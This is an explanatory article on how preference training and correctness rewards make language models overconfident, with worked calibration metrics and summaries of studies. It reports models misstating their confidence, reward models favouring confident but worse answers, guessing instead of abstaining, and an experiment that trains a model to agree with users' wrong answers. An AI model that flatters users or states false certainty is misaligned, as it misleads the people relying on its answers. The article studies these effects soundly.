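# How Preference Feedback and Correctness Rewards Make Language Models Overconfident

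## What does it mean for a language model to lose calibration?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. These probabilities can also be used to measure the model's confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, and after this pre-training, models tend to be fairly well calibrated, at least on questions with short answers. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into a usable assistant. Part of post-training raises the probability of responses preferred by human raters or by a model that predicts their preferences.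 Another part, newer and now common, rewards the model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. After post-training, models are usually overconfident.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Versions trained further on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers flattened their probabilities with one fixed correction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also documented that preference training had hurt GPT-4's calibration. Developers have mostly stopped reporting this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public documents for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outside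 researchers therefore have to measure calibration themselves, mostly on models whose weights are public.

### Calibration error and ranking

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The usual way to put a number on miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

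$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is one of the groups. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them it has a confidence of 0.9 and gets four right, so accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. On the other five it has a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right, so accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

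AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. The ten answers contain six right and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

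Now keep the ten answers as they are and change only the confidence:

| Confidence on the five answers with four right | Confidence on the five answers with two right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.369 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The second row shows a typical case of overconfidence. Both numbers have gone up and ECE has more than doubled, but AUROC is unchanged because every pair has kept its order. In the third row, the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, so ECE drops to zero and AUROC drops to chance.

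The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. It penalises both faults, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it confidence $p$, the expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the third row shows.

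Calibration and ranking ability also differ in real models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 post-trained chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others (a correlation of −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). Ranking ability, measured by AUROC, rose strongly with accuracy, from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. That is fair for capable models on multiple-choice questions, but they did not measure the same models before post-training, so their data cannot show how much ranking ability was lost in the process.

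ECE can also improve while the ranking gets worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with different methods. The copy trained on preferences ended with a lower ECE than it started with because its accuracy rose towards its inflated confidence. But its AUROC fell to 0.785, against 0.879 for a copy trained by plain imitation. Across models more generally, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports a weak average correlation of −0.147 between the two measures.

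Rescaling a model's confidence scores while keeping their order can bring them back down if training has only inflated them, but it can't recover the right order if training has scrambled it.

### Three places to read confidence

All of these figures depend on where the researcher reads the confidence, and there are three common choices.

Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, calculated as the product of the individual token probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens, researchers often take the $T$-th root of this product so that long answers don't get low confidence just because they are long. The measure takes little extra computation because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. Its weakness is that it depends on the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and the model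 has to split its probability among them.

Sampled confidence avoids this problem. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the responses that mean the same thing, and takes the share that falls in the largest group. If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", sampled confidence is 0.7. This requires running the model 50 times instead of once.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its text, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words such as "probably". Users of a chat product see only this kind, but automatic systems that decide when to pass a question to a human can use any of the three kinds of confidence.

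Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the readings are not interchangeable, because a model may have good token-probability confidence and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. Training can also move them separately. If a model always answers "Paris" but in a dozen phrasings, each phrasing has a low probability, and training it to use just one will sharply raise token-probability confidence while sampled confidence stays at 1. On a harder question, training might raise sampled confidence from 0.6 to 0.95 while the model still writes "I'm not certain". A claim that some method "hurts calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reading of confidence it refers to. For instance, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that a score based on disagreement among samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in pre-trained models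 and 0.51 in post-trained ones, a much worse result than Plaut and colleagues got from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

### The usual order of training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model computes probabilities for the next token in a sequence from its training text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

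Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to imitate them, using the same cross-entropy loss as before.

Developers next train the model on preference feedback, which is judgments of which of two responses is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model to predict those judgments and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

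The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on a correctness reward. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and a program returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the others.

Huang and colleagues follow one family of models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B through this sequence, from base model to SFT to DPO to RLVR. Not every model goes through every step. OpenAI describes GPT-4 as pre-trained and then fine-tuned with RLHF, while the Qwen3 models finish with GRPO. Developers release the final model as an "instruct" or "chat" model, often alongside its base model, which makes before-and-after comparisons possible.

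### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. If a token is the right continuation with probability $q$ and the model gives it $p$, the expected loss is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the pre-training loss, so it makes sense that next-token probabilities come out roughly calibrated. When the whole answer is one letter, as in a multiple-choice question, calibrated next-token probabilities are also calibrated answer probabilities.

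Calibration is harder to explain for open questions, because pre-training never scores the meaning of a whole response. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why sampled confidence can be calibrated anyway. Suppose that on all the questions where a model's sampled confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple adjustment on those questions would lower its loss. Multiplying the probability of every response that expresses the most common answer by about 0.64, then renormalising, brings that answer's probability down from 70% to 60%. This reduces expected loss by about 0.023 per question (in natural-log units), which is small, but training for long enough on enough text should be enough to achieve it.

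They prove that this works in both directions. A model is perfectly calibrated in sampled confidence, on a given set of questions, if and only if no adjustment of this type lowers its cross-entropy loss there. The adjustments are those that raise or lower the probability of the favourite answer by an amount that depends only on how confident the model is. The core of the proof is short. Write $c$ for the sampled confidence on a question, $r$ for 1 if the favourite answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\tau(c)$ for the size of the nudge at each confidence level. The loss $L$ changes, for a small nudge of strength $\varepsilon$, at the rate

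$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - r)\bigr]$$

This is zero for every function $\tau$ only if the average of $r$ equals $c$ at every level of confidence, which is the definition of calibration. Because the loss is convex in these adjustments, larger steps do not reduce it either.

The theorem does not by itself show that real base models are calibrated. That conclusion requires two further steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge are weaker. The first is the assumption that pre-training leaves no easily learnable improvement unused. The second is that the adjustment is easy to learn when the model can easily compute the distribution over its own eventual answers from the question alone. It needs that distribution because it writes one token at a time, so lowering the probability of all "Paris" answers means adjusting from the first token.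 They prove a version of the second step, in which a small circuit can carry out the adjustment if it has access to the model's intermediate confidences about its eventual answer, and they treat the whole argument as a conjecture to test.

The conjecture implies that even a base model may be miscalibrated on hard mathematics problems when it uses chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning before it answers. The final answer to such a problem is not predictable from the question alone, which is why the reasoning helps.

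### The test over 650 configurations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on base and instruct versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought, which was used only on the mathematics sets. For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where string matching was not enough. They then compared the largest group's share of the responses with its accuracy, using a smoothed variant of ECE.

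Base models that answered with a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated on all four datasets. Size made no visible difference, and even models under a billion parameters were well calibrated despite getting far fewer answers right. Base models that used chain-of-thought on the mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always correct but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Instruct models were miscalibrated in many settings and typically overconfident. With chain-of-thought, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics set.

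A further check supports the proposed mechanism, not just the observed pattern. The researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would eventually give. The underlying model was well calibrated where the add-on learned this well and poorly calibrated where it did not, which was mostly in the chain-of-thought runs. This evidence is only suggestive, since it consists of fifteen data points from one model family on one dataset.

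Pre-training does not guarantee calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were clearly not calibrated on question answering. These models were older and weaker than newer base models, and the study measured the probabilities of the answers, which also depend on phrasing. Either could explain why the result differs from those for newer base models, and nobody seems to have separated the two. Format affects calibration in newer base models as well. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", calibration got noticeably worse even in their largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

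Most of the 650 evaluations compare a base model with a finished instruct model, so we can't tell from them which stage of post-training harmed calibration. For Mistral-7B, though, the researchers had the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. SFT uses cross-entropy, so the theory covers it, at least on questions like those in its training examples. But this is a single model lineage, and none of its versions was trained with correctness rewards.

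The theory does not guarantee calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR because none of them minimises a proper scoring rule on the answers. Under such a rule, a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss, and training makes that improvement. When the objective is a reward, cutting the favourite answer's probability from 70% to 60% still lowers the cross-entropy, but training no longer pushes the model to make that change and may push it the other way. Nakkiran and colleagues add that their theory does not rule out calibration in models trained this way either.

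## How does preference feedback reward a confident tone?

In RLHF, a bias about tone in the raters' choices can carry over to the reward model's scores and then to the language model's answers. Researchers have measured this bias at all three stages, with mixed results.

A reward model $R$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. Developers usually train it with this loss:

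$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The rater chose response $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability that the rater picks $y_c$. If raters choose one kind of response over another with probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest when the gap equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This loss is the same cross-entropy that developers use in pre-training, so it is a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of the rater's choice. Suppose raters pick the response without "I'm not sure" 60 times out of 100 when the two responses are otherwise equal. A reward model that has learnt this perfectly scores the unhedged response about 0.41 higher, whether or not its answer is right. The language model then learns to leave the hedge out, and hard training can turn a slight preference among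 raters into something the model does almost every time, an effect called preference collapse.

### What the raters chose

A common explanation for overconfident chatbots is that raters like answers that sound sure. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) tested this on four preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. They compared how often expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's") and doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") appeared in chosen and rejected responses.

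Words of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen responses and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so raters didn't favor them and, if anything, slightly disliked them. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Within pairs, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with words of certainty. They chose text with words of doubt 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with words of certainty.

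If raters punish doubt, as these results suggest, training removes the language model's hedges and leaves plain statements. Under the common explanation, that raters reward certainty, training would instead add phrases such as "I'm 100% sure".

Readers take plain statements as confident ones, though. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's answer, and asked them whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Participants relied on the agent 89% of the time after words of certainty, 86% after a plain opening, and 10% after words of doubt. Removing a hedge therefore changes readers' behaviour about as much as replacing it with "I'm certain".

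In a longer version of the game, participants also saw Marvin's full answers and learnt after each round whether they had decided well. When Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 of 50 rounds, participants decided correctly in 76% of those rounds and 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. A separate group, whose Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers, recovered to 98% in the later rounds. Each group had only 25 people, all based in the United States, but the lasting harm from early overconfidence is large.

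Raters compared whole responses, and hedged responses may be worse in ways that the researchers' counts can't correct for. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own experiment, in which nine chat models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families answered 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 different prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty. Answers with words of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with words of doubt 32% of the time. Suppose a rater ignored tone, always picked the right answer when only one of the two was right, and otherwise flipped a coin. Shown one answer of each kind, this rater would pick the confident one about 60% of the time (0.5 plus half of the difference between 0.53 and 0.32). This preference for confident answers is at least as large as the one in the rater data.

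This calculation is only an illustration, since the nine models' answers did not come from the preference datasets and real raters often can't tell which answer is right. But it means that the counts don't establish that raters punish the hedge itself. They may be punishing the vagueness or errors that come with it. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge. If raters dislike hedges as such, developers could instruct them differently. But if they dislike unhelpful answers, hedges are penalized partly because they appear in those answers, and a reward model needs examples of answers that are both useful and hedged to learn the difference.

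### A reward model's scores for bare phrases

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model directly. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained it on the same four datasets. The researchers gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and responses that consisted only of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". They tested 183 question-response pairs built from 30 common phrases. The average scores and the participants' reliance on Marvin were as follows:

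| Phrase | Average reward score | How often participants relied on Marvin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Words of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| Words of doubt | −1.86 | 10% |

The order matches the raters' choices, with plain statements highest and doubt lowest. The drop from plain statements to words of certainty (3.21) is larger than the drop from certainty to doubt (2.67), which contradicts the idea that reward models simply favour a show of certainty.

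The size of the gaps is harder to believe. Under the usual loss, a gap of 5.88 between plain statements and words of doubt would mean that raters choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. Even on a generous reading of the rater data, in which plain text wins 59 comparisons out of 100, the gap should be about 0.36. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild bias, but so may the test, because none of the responses contained an answer. The reward model was scoring unfinished sentences, which are rare in preference data, and a response that stops after "I think it's" is bad for reasons other than its hedge. The test supports the direction of the bias but is weak evidence of how strongly it would affect a complete answer.

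### Identical answers with different confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and varied the stated confidence. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction before each prompt asking for a response followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

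They compared four modes. In the first, the control, the pairs had no confidence scores and no added instruction. In the second, the reward model compared two copies of the same chosen response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The third did the same with a rejected response. In the fourth, the rejected response carried the high score and the chosen response the low one. The table gives the results for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO. A DPO-trained model also works as a reward model, because the change in a response's probability from before DPO to after can be used as the response's score.

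| Mode | Which response counts | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores | Rejected response wins | 8% | 25% |
| Two copies of the chosen response | High-confidence copy wins | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the rejected response | High-confidence copy wins | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected with high score against chosen with low score | Rejected response wins | 59% | 36% |

The second mode doesn't show a fault, because a chosen response is usually good and high confidence fits it. The third mode does, because a reward model that rewarded honest confidence would score the worse responses higher when they carried low confidence, but ArmoRM scored them higher with high confidence 87% of the time. The fourth mode shows that this bias can change which response scores higher. ArmoRM gave the worse response the higher score in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, and in 59% when the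 worse response carried high confidence and the better one low confidence.

Leng and colleagues repeated the test on 15 models. With the instruction in place, all 15 usually scored the confident copy of a rejected response higher. For 10 of them, adding a high confidence score to the worse response and a low one to the better response was enough to make the worse response win most of the time.

The result depends heavily on the instruction to give a confidence score. When the scores were attached without that instruction, the confident copy of the rejected response still won most comparisons in 13 of the 15 models, but usually by a smaller margin, and ArmoRM's 87% fell to 53%. In the fourth mode, the worse response no longer won most comparisons in any model. The instruction explains what the number means, so the bias is strongest where the score is a meaningful part of the response. A user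 who never asks a chatbot for a confidence score would not trigger the strong form of the bias.

Adding a line such as "Confidence: 2" to a complete answer avoids one problem with the phrases that Zhou and colleagues used. But it may not resemble real hedging, because people who are unsure rarely give a full, fluent answer and then rate it 2 out of 10. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models generally contain no such scores, so the models have to extrapolate when they evaluate responses that include them. A reward model might respond to a low number at the end of a text as it would to a bad review of that text, whatever the number is supposed to describe.

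A rejected response also isn't necessarily wrong. One that the researchers print as an example is a sensible paragraph on how to clean a car, with "Confidence: 2" at the end. RewardBench's makers rejected it in favor of a better paragraph, but a reader could fairly think it deserves a higher confidence score. Some of the preference for high scores on rejected responses may therefore be reasonable. The test shows that these reward models favor a high confidence score with little regard to quality. It doesn't show how they would score "I think it's Nouakchott" against "It's Nouakchott".

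All 15 models were public by the time the paper appeared in 2025, and reward models trained since then may behave differently. Among these models, high accuracy on the original pairs did not prevent a bias toward confidence. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picked the better response in 93% of the original pairs, the best result of the 15, yet it gave the higher score to the confident copy of a rejected response 82% of the time with the instruction and 59% without it. A newer reward model with a better benchmark score could still have the same bias, so developers would need to run this test on it separately.

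### Stated confidence before and after training

Zhou and colleagues compared language models at different stages of training, using prompts that asked for expressions of certainty. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model (davinci) and the version after SFT (text-davinci-002) produced more words of doubt than words of certainty. The reverse was true of the version after RLHF (text-davinci-003). LLaMA-2 base models and their chat versions showed the same reversal, but the chat versions had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

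The prompts may explain why this differs from the rater data, which show no preference for words of certainty. The models were prompted to express how sure they were, which made a plain answer less of an option, and OpenAssistant's reward model scored words of certainty well above words of doubt. Without such a prompt, the nine chat models mostly gave plain answers with no marker of certainty or doubt, as one would expect if training had mainly removed hedges. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's token probabilities, did not change the preference for certainty over doubt. A similar correction improved the calibration of Anthropic's preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions, so a change that improves the calibration of a model's token probabilities can still leave its verbal confidence miscalibrated.

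Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence as a number from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, they compared public Llama-3-8B and Tulu-2-7B models before and after preference training. The Llama model was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF that raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small, limited steps. The Tulu model was trained with DPO. Both SFT versions gave a spread of scores, while both preference-trained versions put most of their answers in the highest confidence groups. The pattern was the same on five other datasets.

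To allow a closer comparison, they then trained models themselves. They started from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, ran PPO on 20,480 prompts, and tested each model on six datasets, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. This gives 24 comparisons of a model before and after PPO. They also ran a second kind of PPO in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward could depend on the score itself.

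Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' results, although they write that it made calibration worse. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13, and AUROC fell in 15. On Mistral-7B, DPO raised ECE in 6 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other 6.

Although the ECE results are mixed, the models' confidence changed consistently. When a model's confidence is above its accuracy in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If some groups are underconfident, that sum is an upper limit. These models were so overconfident that the sum should be close to their true average confidence. The table shows the sum for three of the settings.

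| Setting | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), with reasoning | SFT | 0.548 | 0.437 | 0.985 | 0.514 |
| | PPO | 0.739 | 0.257 | 0.996 | 0.523 |
| | PPO with confidence prompts | 0.743 | 0.255 | 0.998 | 0.504 |
| Llama3-8B, CommonsenseQA, direct answers | SFT | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| | PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
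| | PPO with confidence prompts | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA, direct answers | SFT | 0.774 | 0.163 | 0.937 | 0.560 |
| | PPO | 0.775 | 0.177 | 0.952 | 0.559 |
| | PPO with confidence prompts | 0.776 | 0.185 | 0.960 | 0.567 |

After ordinary PPO, the sum went up in all 24 comparisons. ECE fell only where accuracy rose faster than confidence. In mathematics, for example, Llama's accuracy rose 19 points, while its stated confidence was already near its maximum. The lower ECE therefore reflects more correct answers and doesn't show that PPO made Llama more honest about its mathematics. The same effect made a preference-trained copy of Qwen3-4B look better calibrated in *Know When You're Wrong*.

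The average increase was only about one percentage point, from 0.945 to 0.956. The SFT models were already extremely overconfident before preference training. When Llama's SFT version had to answer GSM8K questions directly, it got 12% right, with an average stated confidence of about 98%. During SFT, a model learns to write the kind of number that its example texts contain. Cross-entropy doesn't prevent overconfidence, because the loss doesn't compare that number with the model's own success rate.

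The PPO runs with confidence prompts give the best evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the language model. In these runs, ECE rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons and AUROC fell in 20. By the same calculation as before, Llama's average stated confidence rose about 5.6 points over the SFT version, compared with 1.1 points for ordinary PPO. Mistral's rose 1.5 points, compared with 1.0. Repeating one instruction so often also made the training prompts less varied than in ordinary PPO, but that would not obviously raise confidence.

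Llama's accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, in three settings: GSM8K with direct answers, and an object-counting task with and without reasoning. The simplest explanation is that Llama rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on every answer, which would make its stated confidence useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Of the 15 models in the RewardBench test, Llama's reward model had the second-strongest preference for the confident copy of a rejected response, at 94%. A developer with a less biased reward model would probably see a smaller effect. Leng and colleagues corrected the bias either by retraining the reward model or by adjusting its scores during PPO, and both corrections mostly lowered ECE.

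### A reward for agreeing with the user

Rewarding approval can also make a model overconfident through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained a model to be sycophantic and measured whether its calibration suffered.

The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training. The second was trained with SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, to control for the effect of fine-tuning on trivia. The third was trained with GRPO on the same questions, but each prompt proposed a wrong answer and asked the model whether it agreed. A response earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for anything else. It could earn up to 0.5 more for using words such as "definitely" and "absolutely". Sahoo justified this bonus by claiming that people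 rate confident-sounding responses more highly, but Zhou and colleagues found no support for this in their preference data.

Sahoo then tested all three versions on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five school subjects, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. ECE was 0.097 for the untouched model, 0.099 after neutral SFT and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one group of answers rose in the same order, from 0.199 to 0.213 to 0.223. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. A permutation test, which reshuffles the results between two models to see how often a difference that large appears by chance, gave p = 0.38 for the sycophancy-trained model against the untouched one and p = 0.41 against the neutral one. The "collapse" in the title refers to where Sahoo thinks the trend would lead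 with more training.

The training lasted only 750 steps, and the model was resistant to it. Sahoo checked three of the model's responses before training, and two of them corrected the user's wrong answer. The training loss was still rising when the run ended. Sahoo estimates that detecting an ECE difference of 0.006 reliably would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, so the study could not have ruled out a small effect.

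There are two further reasons to be careful about using this result in either direction. First, the reward came from a fixed word-matching rule, without human preferences or a learned reward model, so the experiment tests what would happen if approval worked as Sahoo assumed. Second, the reward acted on the words of the response, while the test measured confidence from the probabilities of answer letters. A model could learn to write "absolutely, you're right" to a user without changing the probability it gives to option B on a biology question. Leng and colleagues measured confidence from the model's own stated scores, where a reward for tone would show up first.

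## What does a correctness reward teach a model about its own uncertainty?

A correctness reward uses no rater or reward model, so raters' preferences about tone can't influence it. But scoring every answer 1 or 0 gives the model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right, a guess scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

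Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They mainly criticize benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The same reasoning applies when the score is a training reward.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much accuracy scoring can hide. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

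GRPO adjusts the model according to how far each sample's reward is above or below its group's average. If the model produces ten samples for one question, of which five are "I don't know" and five are attempts, one of them right, the average reward is 0.1. The right attempt then gets an adjustment of +0.9 and each of the other nine samples gets −0.1. Together, the attempts gain 0.5 and the abstentions lose 0.5, even though four of the five attempts were wrong. (GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.) If all five attempts had been wrong, every reward would equal the average and nothing would change. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions the model sometimes gets right. It affects questions the model never gets right only if the model generalizes from the others.

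### Refusals of unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of a group average. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but on these problems that reply earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

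They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems, 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key condition, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8% after training. Refusal rates after training were below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models were already poor at refusing before training, with average rates between 0 and about 20%.

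Shi and colleagues also tested a reward for abstaining. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from refusing none to refusing 79%. The refusal rate of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems, and the model needed 30%. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, with larger losses on one small competition set (57% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The runs differed only in the training mix and what it rewarded, so this is good evidence that the models had rarely refused because abstaining earned no reward.

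These results are weaker evidence about what the models learned. Only replies with the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as refusals, so a response failed if it worded its refusal differently or explained why the problem was unsolvable but still gave a number. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but it could also have learned to refuse anything that doesn't look like a solvable mathematics problem. All five of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

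### Confidence that nothing grades

A correctness reward penalises a model for abstaining but not for expressing doubt in other ways. Preference feedback, by contrast, can lower the score of a right answer because of its phrasing. If the correct answer is 17, a correctness reward gives 1 to both "It's 17, but I'm not sure about step three" and "It's definitely 17". A wrong answer earns 0 however confidently the model states it. The model's confidence still goes up with training, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

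Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same collection of competition problems as Shi and colleagues. They tracked its confidence on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Average token-probability confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end nearly every response had almost the same high confidence.

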